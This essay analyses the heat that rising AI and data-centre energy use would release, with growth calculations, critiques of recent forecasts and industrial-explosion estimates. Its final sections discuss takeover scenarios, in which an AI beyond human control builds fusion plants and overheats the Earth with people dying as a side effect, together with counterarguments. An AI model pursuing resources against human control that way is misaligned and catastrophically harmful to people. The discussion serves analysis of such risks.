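Running computers through the night lowers the totals, assuming 60% of the electricity passes through batteries. Lithium-ion batteries return 85% to 90% of the electricity they take in, so they would reduce the supply by 6% to 9%. The cheap iron batteries in the lightweight design return only about 55%, so they would reduce it by 27%, and the desert total would fall to between 380 and 475 TW. Power lines between deserts on different continents could replace some of the storage, though they lose some electricity too.

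Solar panels on darker land add less heat per watt, but people and wildlife use more of that land. Thirty-five million square kilometres is about the area of all the world's pasture. Replacing forest with panels would add even less heat through albedo, but clearing the trees would release their carbon and reduce rainfall downwind. Covering all land with panels would warm the Earth by roughly 5 to 6 K and leave no room for farms or cities. At one degree of warming, heat would set the limit only if people were willing to give up an area the size of the Sahara, and otherwise the limit would be the land available for panels.

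Deserts are the obvious place to start. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) places panels on the Sahara to test whether astronomers could detect such a project on another planet, but warns that no large area of the Earth is uninhabited and that desert ecosystems are extremely fragile. Spacing the panels as widely as at Bhadla would leave more ground open, but the whole Sahara would then yield only about 90 TW.

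Solar farms in China's northern deserts grew from almost nothing in 2011 to more than 700 square kilometres in 2023 (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Rapid solar energy development in deserts*). Enough panels to warm the Earth by one degree would cover nearly 14,000 times that area and could power about 6,000 to 12,000 times as much computing equipment as the world's data centres run today.

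## If AI's electricity use keeps growing at today's rate

Data centres would have to draw several thousand times as much power as they do now before their heat warmed the Earth by one degree. If their power use keeps growing by about 15% a year, as it has lately, they will reach that point in the 2080s. Some published estimates are much more alarming. One has the Earth boiling within 67 years, but it applies AI's growth rate to all human energy use. Another puts a critical threshold less than 6.5 years away, but most of the heat it counts is trapped by greenhouse gases.

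### How long growth takes to reach a limit

If power use starts at P₀ and grows at a constant rate r, then after t years it has risen to

P(t) = P₀ × e^(rt)

Setting P(t) equal to a limit L and solving for t gives the time left:

t = ln(L/P₀)/r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. (When r is 0.15, growth compounds continuously and comes to about 16% from one year to the next. For a yearly percentage a, the formula has ln(1 + a) in place of r.)

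Because the logarithm grows slowly, doubling the limit adds only one doubling time (0.69/r), which is 35 years at 2% growth and 4.6 years at 15%. Doubling the growth rate halves the time left, because the rate divides the whole expression.

The IEA puts data centres' electricity use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from the year before, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. The 2024 amount equals 1.5 EJ, or an average of 47 GW. The table shows how many years data centres' electricity use would take to grow from that level to each of four limits.

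| Limit | 2% growth | 5% growth | 15% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 TW (1 K of warming, with feedbacks) | 476 | 190 | 63 | 32 |
| 1,300 TW | 511 | 204 | 68 | 34 |
| 20,000 TW (low estimate for losing the oceans) | 648 | 259 | 86 | 43 |
| 434,000 TW | 801 | 321 | 107 | 53 |

The last limit is nearly 700 times the first, but at 15% annual growth, AI's electricity use would reach it only 43 years after the first. Assuming 15% growth when the true rate is 5% would put the date for reaching 650 TW more than a century too early.

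The starting level of power use, like the exact limit, makes little difference to how long growth can continue. If the amount of computing grew by 15% a year and chips suddenly became 340 times as efficient, power use would fall 340-fold and then take 39 years to return to its old level. That efficiency gain is about all the improvement conventional silicon has left.

### Fifty years of forecasts

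Budyko wrote in 1969 that at the then-current rate of growth, heat from human activity would be comparable with the energy from the Sun in less than 200 years. The world then used about 6 TW, so this required growth of about 5% a year, which was close to the actual rate at the time. Llewellyn and Washington (1977) reported in *Regional and Global Aspects* that world energy use had grown by about 3.5% a year over 50 years and by 5.5% a year in the later half of that period, but they also saw growth beginning to slow.

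The radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner expected trouble much sooner in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975). His "doomsday" years, when people would run out of space or food or overheat the planet directly, fell between 2020 and 2050, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), which updates his calculations. At 5.5% annual growth, world energy use would have risen from 8 TW in 1975 to more than 100 TW today, and would reach about 450 TW by 2050. Actual use today is about 20 TW.

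Later forecasters used lower rates. According to Balbi and Lingam, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson projected in 2008 that waste heat would warm the Earth by about 10 K in 350 years. *Limits to clean energy* (2008), a blog post on Chaisson's work, puts the same warming about 450 years away. If climate feedbacks are left out, these dates correspond to growth of about 2% and 1.6% a year, so a difference of less than half a percentage point moves the date by a century. In 2022 the physicist Tom Murphy used 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy meant this as proof that such growth has to stop.

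Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grew by 1% a year, a planet like the Earth would become dangerously hot within about 1,000 years. They count from around 1800, when people used 0.7 TW. Energy use has grown faster than 1% a year since then, so less time remains. If it grew by 1% a year from today's 20 TW, warming would reach their 6 K threshold in about 630 years.

| Forecast | Growth per year | What happens | When |
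|---|---|---|---|
| Budyko, 1969 | about 5% (implied) | Human heat rivals sunlight | Within 200 years |
| Chaisson, 2008 | about 2% (implied) | 10 K of warming | 350 years |
| Murphy, 2022 | 2.3% | Surface reaches 373 K | Just over 400 years |
| Balbi and Lingam | 1% | 6 K of warming | About 1,000 years, counted from 1800 |

World energy use has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1964. At that rate, waste heat from human energy use would match the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about 400 years. Budyko expected this within two centuries; his arithmetic was sound, but growth has slowed since he wrote.

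### Boiling in 67 years

The most dramatic of the new forecasts appears in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (April 2026), by Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin. They write that AI's electricity demand has grown 12.7% a year since 2015 and 15% a year over the last five years. Their figures cover all data centres, not just AI, since the 1.5% of world electricity they assign to AI in 2024 matches the 415 TWh that all data centres used.

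Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when growth at various rates would reach five limits. Growth reaches the fuel limit when people have used up all non-renewable energy. Nearly all of that energy is in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. The "Kelvin Limit" is the amount of waste heat that would bring the Earth to 373 K. The other three limits are all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, the Sun's entire output, and the power of all the stars a civilisation could reach by expanding at the speed of light.

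If energy use grows at a rate r and the energy comes from an expanding sphere of stars, the sphere's volume must also grow at r, and its radius at r/3. The edge must therefore move faster than light once the radius exceeds 3c/r, which is 300 light-years at 1% annual growth but only 20 light-years at 15%. Von Hoerner argued in 1975 that settling other stars could not solve the problem of population growth, even with perfect technology.

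The deuterium in the oceans holds 15.8 trillion EJ, which would supply the world for 25 billion years at its present rate of energy use, but for only 147 years if that use kept growing at 15%.

The 67 years for the Kelvin Limit come from k/r, where k is the logarithm in the time formula and r is the annual growth rate. For this limit k is 10.0, which gives 1,000 years at 1% growth and 67 at 15%. But Nachtrieb and Smith start from 633 EJ a year, roughly the world's total energy use. Data centres used 1.5 EJ of electricity in 2024, about 0.24% of that. For the 67-year figure to hold, the energy used by cars, steelworks and home heating would also have to grow by 15% a year, starting now, whereas world energy use grew by 1.3% in 2025.

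At 15% growth, starting from data centres alone adds ln(633/1.5)/0.15, or 40 years, to every date.

| Limit | All energy use, 1% growth | All energy use, 15% growth | Data centres only, 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth intercepts | 910 years | 60 years | 101 years |
| Surface at 373 K | 1,000 years | 67 years | 107 years |
| All deuterium and other fuel | 1,930 years | 147 years | 187 years |
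| Whole output of the Sun | 3,060 years | 204 years | 244 years |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 4,360 years | 237 years | 277 years |

Energy use outside data centres hardly affects the later dates. If it grows by 2% a year while data centres' use grows by 15%, including it brings forward the date when heat reaches 650 TW by less than a year.

The Kelvin Limit also has a temperature error. Nachtrieb and Smith do not state the Earth's starting temperature, but their value of k implies about 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space. They compare this with a surface temperature of 373 K, the boiling point of water, although the surface is at 288 K today. Their limit is therefore 434,000 TW, about twice the 220,000 TW that follows from using the surface temperature throughout. Correcting the error shortens the time to reach the limit only from 67 to 62 years,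 because that time depends on the logarithm of the limit.

Both limits leave out the effect of water vapour, which lowers the point at which the Earth could begin to lose its oceans to about 20,000 to 35,000 TW. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 15% a year, it would reach that range after 86 to 90 years. It would reach 650 TW, enough for one degree of warming, after about 63 years, or around 2087. If reactors supplied the electricity, their extra heat would bring the same warming about seven years sooner.

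A simulation later in the paper avoids the main mistake. Demand from AI grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%. Solar panels cover the Earth's land in about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in about 2200. The formula gives similar dates for data centres alone, which would need all the electricity that panels on all land could supply by 2102 and would use up the deuterium by 2211. But the simulation tracks fuel, power plants and demand, not temperature. If growth continued at 15% until the deuterium ran out, the Earth would by then have to be hotter than the surface of the Sun to shed the heat.

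Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050. Starting from 1.5% of the total and growing 15% a year, AI's electricity use would match all other demand in 2052 if that demand stays flat, or in 2056 if it grows 2% a year.

The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) assumes that the 67 years start from data centres alone, which is understandable given the paper's title. The post rightly adds that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 373 K, and that making ever more servers also takes energy.

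Smith's employer would benefit if computing moved off the Earth, and the paper calls solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing. That is a reason to check the numbers carefully, though anyone can repeat the calculation. The paper's general point, that steady growth would reach even enormous limits within a few centuries, is correct.

### The claim of "less than 6.5 years"

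William and Lei Zhu (2026) give a still shorter deadline in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They write that heat from human activity will breach critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They propose that AI's heat should count as a tenth planetary boundary. The existing nine are limits, such as those on climate change and species loss, within which some scientists think humanity can safely operate.

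The threshold they use is 1.5 °C of global warming above pre-industrial temperatures, which they take to be 0.3 °C away. They multiply this by a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, which leaves room for another 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide by the heat that the Earth gains each year:

1.42 × 10²³ joules ÷ 2.19 × 10²² joules per year ≈ 6.5 years

The yearly gain is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared it emits to space. It is 1.36 watts per square metre, or about 690 TW. The imbalance exists mainly because greenhouse gases hold back infrared and the oceans have not yet warmed enough to restore the balance. Zhu and Zhu call carbon emissions its primary driver and AI's heat "currently a minor factor". The 6.5 years are therefore an estimate of how long global warming might take to pass 1.5 °C, and would be almost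 the same without AI.

Their later equation obscures this because it defines the imbalance as the waste heat from human activity and AI, minus whatever AI saves by making the economy more efficient. All human waste heat is only about 20 TW, less than 3% of the imbalance. Data centres' electricity use is between one part in 13,000 and one part in 8,000 of the imbalance.

At their 2025 level of consumption, data centres would take about 80,000 years to produce 1.42 × 10²³ joules of heat. If their consumption grew by 15% a year, they would take about 63 years, assuming none of the heat escaped to space.

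Zhu and Zhu also describe a future in which heat from unrestrained AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would require AI to release an average of 200 to 430 TW of heat throughout that period, starting now, which is at least ten times humanity's current total energy use.

The paper also misinterprets its 1.5 °C threshold, which is a target from the Paris climate agreement. The risk of lasting damage rises as the Earth warms towards and beyond 1.5 °C, but scientists do not expect a general collapse at that temperature. The paper treats it as the point beyond which the global ecosystem collapses because warming has "exceeded" the planet's heat capacity. Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm something by one degree, so nothing can exceed it.

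All human energy use adds 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Mark Flanner, who ran the climate simulations described earlier, told Common Dreams (2009) that greenhouse gases then had about 100 times the effect of waste heat, and that he expected the two to be equal in 200 years if non-renewable energy use kept growing at the same rate. The time formula still gives about 200 years today, with growth of 2.1% a year and a ratio of nearly 70. If data centres' energy use kept growing at 15% a year, their heat alone could match today's warming from added greenhouse gases in 68 years. Until then, whether data centres run on gas or solar power will usually matter far more for the climate than the heat from their chips.

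### What 15% growth would require

Growth of 15% a year is a reasonable assumption for the next few years. In its latest outlook, the IEA projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That implies growth of 15% to 16% a year from 2025. The next table extends the trend.

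| Average power of data centres | Year at 15% growth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 2044 | About 20 times the 2024 level |
| 3.3 TW | 2052 | All electricity used in 2025 |
| 20 TW | 2064 | All primary energy used in 2025 |
| 215 TW | 2080 | 1 K of warming, on nuclear power |
| 650 TW | 2087 | 1 K of warming, on desert solar at best |
| 5,500 TW | 2102 | Solar panels on all land |

Reaching 650 TW takes nearly 14 doublings from the 2024 level. Data centres' electricity use went through fewer than two between 2015 and 2024, so the forecast extends the trend far beyond the evidence for it.

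This growth would conflict with other forecasts well before then. The IEA expects the world's electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. If data centres' electricity use grew by 15% a year until 2050, they would take about 70% of the increase, leaving only about 30% for all other uses, including electric cars, heating, air conditioning and industry.

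Construction has to speed up as total power grows, because the power added each year is r times the existing total. In 2087 alone, data centres would need almost 100 TW of new power, about five times all the energy people use today. Supplying it with solar panels in bright deserts would mean covering about 1.4 million square kilometres that year, nearly 2,000 times the area of all the solar farms in China's northern deserts in 2023.

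### Reasons growth may slow

Money may run short long before heat becomes a problem. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IMF estimates that world output in 2025 was about $209 trillion, adjusted for price differences between countries. If investment rose by 15% a year from its 2025 level while the world economy grew by 3%, it would reach a tenth of world output after 33 years and all of it after 52. Cheaper hardware per watt or faster economic growth would delay this. The IEA notes that companies can no longer pay for all data-centre investment themselves, so it now depends on investor sentiment.

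Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow this growth. They expect higher electricity prices to slow construction, but electricity costs much less than the chips it runs, so the effect is probably weak. They also think AI companies may run out of good human-written text for training by about 2032. That would slow growth in training more than growth in the use of finished models, which needs no new training data. Finally, they expect the industry to shift from training to inference, where each task takes little power, but the number of tasks could easily make up for that.

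Efficiency has improved rapidly without reducing total demand. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But agents, video generation and models that reason at length can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than these. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the tenfold gain applied to everything they did, their workload grew about fifteenfold.

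AI could also save energy elsewhere. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimate that planning the best routes for the world's large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They also warn of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and so increases its total use.

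The IEA finds that proven uses of AI could save more than 13 EJ a year by 2035 if companies and governments removed the barriers to adopting them. It also finds that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4%, which could cancel the savings. Even if it did not, data centres growing at 15% a year would use more than 13 EJ a year by 2038. If AI eliminated all other human energy use, which is 20 TW, data centres would use that much by 2064.

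Demand for computing may level off. According to a paper quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, visions of civilisations using a star's whole output are based on a fixed growth rate, and even a much larger population would not need so much energy. This argument is convincing for heating, transport and food, since a person can use only so much of each, but less so for AI, because the number of machines at work does not depend on the number of people.

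A gradual slowdown would keep data centres far below any global heat limit. If their growth rate began at 15% and halved every ten years, their power use would level off at about 0.4 TW. If the rate halved every 20 years, power use would level off at 3.6 TW, slightly more than the world's present electricity use. Power use would reach 650 TW only if the growth rate took more than 44 years to halve.

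### Reasons growth may quicken

The 15% rate is an average of the fast growth of AI data centres and the slower growth of older ones. As AI's share rises, the average moves towards AI's own rate. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. That is half the 2025 rate but still well above 15%. The IEA also thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its central projection, once new factories ease the shortages of chips and electrical equipment.

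Zhu and Zhu expect demand to grow faster than exponentially because AI agents can give work to other agents without waiting for a person to ask. This could remove a limit on demand, but the agents would still need chips and power.

Power use could also grow faster once chips stop becoming more efficient. If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year and power use grows by 15%, computing grows by more than 60% a year. Once conventional chips stop improving, perhaps in the 2040s, power use would have to grow by more than 60% a year to keep up that pace, though it is more likely that computing would grow more slowly.

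If AI-focused data centres averaged 20 GW in 2025 and their electricity use kept growing by 50% a year, they would reach 650 TW in about 2051. The industries that supply their chips and power would have to double their output roughly every 21 months. Sustaining that pace would probably require machines that can build power plants and computers with little human labour.

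## If robots build power plants and computers without human labour

If robots could build power plants, factories and more robots without human labour, the supply of workers would no longer limit the growth of energy use. If energy use then doubled every year, it would rise from 20 TW to 650 TW in about five years, producing enough heat for one degree of warming. Nobody has built such robots, and economists disagree about how fast an economy would grow with them. But the energy and materials needed to build power plants and factories would not prevent growth at this pace, and might allow much faster growth.

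### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe this process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect physical production to take off later and more slowly than AI research. A company can copy a trained AI system millions of times almost at once, but making millions of robots would take years.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by monitoring their work through phones and telling them how to improve it. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by doubling each worker's productivity, tripling firms' output through better management, and doubling the manual workforce with people who lost office jobs. This stage needs no new robots, but workers would have to accept constant supervision, and huge numbers of office staff would have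 to take up manual work. The tenfold estimate also depends on the best firms owing their lead to management that others can copy, rather than to better sites or equipment.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Mines, factories and machines would together have to be able to produce every part of their own network, but no single robot would have to copy itself. Robots must match good human workers at every task in the chain, including repairs, and the AI that controls them must be cheap. Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that cheap AI labour would follow soon, because the price of a given level of AI capability falls rapidly every year. Energy, raw materials and permits would also have to keep up.

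The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of larger structures. Small things can copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface relative to their volume to take in material through. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. These animals show that fast copying is possible, but they do not have to produce steel beams or computer chips, so this stage depends on technology that nobody has demonstrated.

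### How fast present technology could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the second stage in two ways. The first compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (they mistakenly write "billion"), so it could reproduce its own capital in about two years. They think good AI management could make this two to four times faster.

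The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A robot that works day and night, twice as productively as an average worker, would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also means building the factories that make them, and building factories quickly is expensive. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one year.

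The main text's final estimate of the doubling time is about a year, while an appendix gives "a few years". Past growth fits the slower figure better. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high.

Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a much more detailed estimate in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* uses government tables that record what each of 398 US industries buys from the others. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, then

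x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and K the equipment needed to produce it. The growth rate g is the largest value for which the equation has a solution, so it is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together. Binder adds robots at $30,000 each and enough computing to replace human workers.

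| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories on emergency schedules, poorer ores, construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with factories running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency schedules, with part of output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Emergency schedules, no buildings or equipment for human staff, no delays | 1.15 | 7 months |
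| The same, with all energy from present solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* explains the changes behind the faster rates, such as removing facilities that only human workers need and building cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. The least certain input is the computing needed to match a human brain, which Binder assumes is 10¹⁵ operations per second, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing each cost ten times as much, and factories kept today's schedules, the economy would still double in just over two years.

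These rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of machine builders, metalworks and power plants. Today's economy would first have to change. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, investors divert a share of the existing economy's output to a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it produces. If the old economy produces a constant Y each year and investors divert a share s, the automated sector's capital after t years is

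K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose the old economy's capital is worth 1.7 years of its output, as in the United States, and g is 0.59. If 5% of output is diverted to the automated sector each year, that sector's capital matches the old economy's after about five years, or after about four if 10% is diverted. Extra investment brings the date forward but does not change the growth rate that follows.

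### Energy payback time as a cap on growth

A power system that takes T years to produce the energy that went into building it can add at most 1/T of its own capacity each year, even if all its output goes into expansion. The growth rate therefore obeys

g ≤ 1/T

and the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T. T is the energy payback time. Most present power sources have a payback time of around a year, so they could double every eight months or so at best.

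In Binder's all-electric economy, solar power takes 1.6 years to replace itself, by far the longest of any sector, while machine-tool makers take about a month. With today's fuels, energy limits growth less. Making all energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy would still have to build its factories.

Solar panels take so long to generate the energy used to make them mainly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months could use panels that lasted only a year. Binder therefore designed the lightest system that would work for that long, using the thin plastic panels and iron batteries described earlier. Making the panel alone takes about 4.1 million joules per square metre. At a sunny site, each square metre delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy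 in just over a day.

The rest of the system takes longer. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the energy cost comes to 900,000 joules per watt:

900,000 joules per watt ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 10.4 days

Nearly two-thirds of this energy goes into cables, converters and transmission towers. Data centres can avoid most of that by being built next to the panels, since sending results over optical fibre takes very little energy. With batteries but no long power line, the payback time falls to 4.3 days.

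Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic, however good the process is. If every material took only this minimum, the 1,000-kilometre system would take 3.4 days to produce the energy used to build it.

### What lengthens the doubling time

The ten-day figure leaves out the energy that goes into building factories. A factory that runs for decades spreads this energy over an enormous output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old. Suppose a production step adds d days to the payback time, and its factory takes b days to process as much energy as went into building it. The step then really adds d × (1 + gb) days. Adding up all the steps turns the cap on growth into

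g × (T₀ + gC) = 1

where T₀ is the payback time with free factories and C is the sum of d × b. For the 1,000-kilometre system with batteries, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 square days. Solving for g gives 5.4% a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Aluminium smelters contribute the most to C, followed by the plants that make transmission towers.

Delays slow growth further, because the energy spent on a panel still in a warehouse could have been used to build something else. If the economy doubles every 16 days, energy spent ten days early could have produced about 50% growth in that time. Binder includes the time needed to process materials and build factories, which is two to five weeks per factory in this model.

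| System | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, free factories | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the panels, daytime only | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Beside the panels, with batteries | 4.3 days | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |
| 1,000 km away, daytime only | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |

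Even if transport and waiting add 12 days to every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If factories needed as much capital as today's, the third system would take 32 days to double, not counting delays.

These figures describe what might be possible after decades of engineering, and nobody has built the system. One of the battery catalysts must last a year in this design, but researchers have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. Two to five weeks to build a complete smelter is extremely optimistic. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, known for its fast construction, took 168 days, and most factories take one to two years.

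Long construction times matter more as growth speeds up. If a factory takes a year to build, its owners have to plan for twice the present demand when the economy doubles every year, and 4,096 times the present demand when it doubles every month. Growth that fast is possible only if nearly every essential factory takes weeks to build.

Chips are therefore a likely obstacle. A commenter on *Part 1* argued that cutting-edge chip production would be the main bottleneck, perhaps not at the first doubling but by the fourth. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could offset long lead times by building more chip factories earlier. This answer works if the economy doubles once a year, but it is much less convincing if the economy doubles every few weeks, because chipmaking depends on long chains of specialised machines. In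 today's economy, chip factories take about 235 days to process as much energy as went into building them. With a 16-day doubling time, each chip would account for about eleven times the energy used to make it directly. Binder concedes that chips, robots and vehicles may limit growth more than energy does.

Shortages of caesium and iodine would probably force changes to the panel design before they stopped growth.

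### From 20 to 650 terawatts

The increase from 20 to 650 TW takes five doublings. Data centres alone would need nearly fourteen, because they start from about 0.05 TW.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | All energy use reaches 650 TW | Data centres alone reach 650 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | Binder, with consumption | 11 years | 30 years |
| 17 months | Binder, present solar panels | 7 years | 20 years |
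| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar | 5 years | 14 years |
| 7 months | Binder, fastest with present technology | 3 years | 8 years |
| 16 days | Binder, minimal solar system | 80 days | 7 months |

The column for all energy use fits an industrial explosion better, because the mines, smelters and robots would give off heat along with the computers. But the times in that column are measured from when automated industry is about as large as today's whole economy. Robots are far from that point. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots ever made, and at 100 watts each these would draw less than 10 megawatts.

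Growth could also speed up as production expands. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. If robots follow this pattern and each halving of cost doubles their growth rate, growth that starts at one doubling a year would complete five doublings in two to four years and fourteen in two to seven years.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 5% of the sunlight that reaches it. That comes to 10,000 TW, nearly twice what solar panels on all the world's land could supply. A limit of 650 TW would allow at most 6.5 trillion robots. That is only about four fewer doublings, so it hardly affects their conclusion that doubling times could become very short before energy runs out.

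Fission reactors are a poor fit for rapid growth because they are large and slow to build. If robots installed enough of Binder's lightweight solar panels in bright deserts to add 650 TW of heat, the panels would weigh almost a billion tonnes, and the robots would have to replace them every year.

Temperatures would lag well behind energy use. If energy use doubled every year, the total heat released by the time it reached 650 TW would warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by only about 0.2 °C. The full 1 °C of warming would follow over decades and centuries, even if growth stopped. If growth continued, the heat would double again within a year. A society that waited for measurable warming would act several doublings too late, so any limit would have to apply to power use.

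### Would an advanced AI boil the oceans?

Some people expect an AI that outgrew human control to heat the Earth until nobody could live on it. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's main scenario, as summarised in *Book review* on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, an AI keeps adding fusion plants until the Earth is too hot for people, though not for factories, and the oceans boil away as coolant. *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky as saying on the podcast Hard Fork that if fusion plants and computing centres spread unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

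The argument assumes that more energy and machines help with almost any goal, so it does not require an AI that hates people. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about resources in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On that assumption, an AI that cared only about its own goal would keep building until the heat harmed its machines, which can tolerate higher temperatures than people can. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares likewise described human deaths as a side effect of an AI's use of resources.

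Fusing the deuterium in the oceans could supply some 4,000 times the energy needed to heat all the seawater to boiling point and evaporate it, which is about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Far less heat would make the Earth uninhabitable. Including climate feedbacks, about nine doublings of today's energy use would eventually cause 12 K of warming, which could make large areas too hot for mammals. Ten doublings could be enough for the planet to begin losing its oceans, but boiling them dry at that power would take thousands of years. To boil the oceans dry within a couple of decades, energy use would have to double every year for 22 years, reaching more than 400 times the power of all the sunlight the Earth intercepts.

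Only fusion could supply that much on the ground. Covering all land with solar panels would warm the Earth by roughly 5 to 6 K. Nanotechnology could cause a heat problem even without a large mass of machines. At 10 kilowatts per kilogram, a power density sometimes quoted for tiny machines, 100 million tonnes of them, or about 12 kilograms per person, would produce the 1,000 TW that Freitas proposed as a limit.

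One reply is that overheating the Earth would gain an AI very little. A contributor to an online discussion agreed that fusion could boil the oceans but expected that it would not, because an industry capable of doing so could also move into space, where sunlight is plentiful and waste heat would not warm the Earth. The contributor guessed that using up the Earth first would save only a few days, and at most several years. People would probably also have some influence over the outcome, even if an AI had taken over. The contributor also expected rivals to have found ways by then to avoid conflicts in which a few days matter.

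The energy figures support the first part of this reply. If launching a kilogram took 500 million joules of rocket fuel, panels as light as Binder's could generate as much energy as their manufacture and launch used in about two days of constant sunlight. The time saved by staying on Earth would then depend mainly on how soon robots could run factories in space. Nobody knows that, so a saving of a few days is only a guess.

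Yudkowsky accepts that the advantage is small but thinks it would be enough. Asked on the podcast Bankless why an AI would not simply leave, he answered that using the Earth's resources would let it colonise the universe slightly earlier, as a *Transcript* of the session records. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, applies the same reasoning to sunlight. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so leaving it alone would cost an AI that collected all the rest almost nothing. By the same proportion, a man with $170 billion could easily give away $77, but this doesn't mean he will give it to any particular stranger who asks. Yudkowsky adds that 800 GW, or 100 watts per person, would be enough to keep everyone's body running. (Growing their food would take far more, perhaps 160 TW of sunlight if crops stored 0.5% of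 it as food, but that is still only a thousandth of what the Earth receives.)

Delay would also sacrifice very little. As the universe expands, about one ten-billionth of the resources within reach becomes unreachable each year. Because sparing the Earth would sacrifice so little, there is good reason to expect that an AI that cared about people even slightly would accept a year's wait to do so, as would people who remain in control. An AI that did not care at all would have no reason to wait, so we cannot predict from physics alone whether an AI would spare the Earth.

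### Would physical limits stop explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output growing by at least 30% a year. They consider it about as likely as not this century if AI can do most or all human work. They think fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to prevent it, because people use only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold and the built-up area about a hundredfold.

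Limiting warming from waste heat to one degree would let energy use grow by a factor of 32, from 20 TW to 650 TW, much less than the factor of a thousand that sunlight allows. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would reach the one-degree limit after 13 years. This would still count as explosive growth by their definition, so their conclusion holds, but the growth could not continue past that point unless people accepted more warming, used energy more efficiently or moved industry off the Earth.

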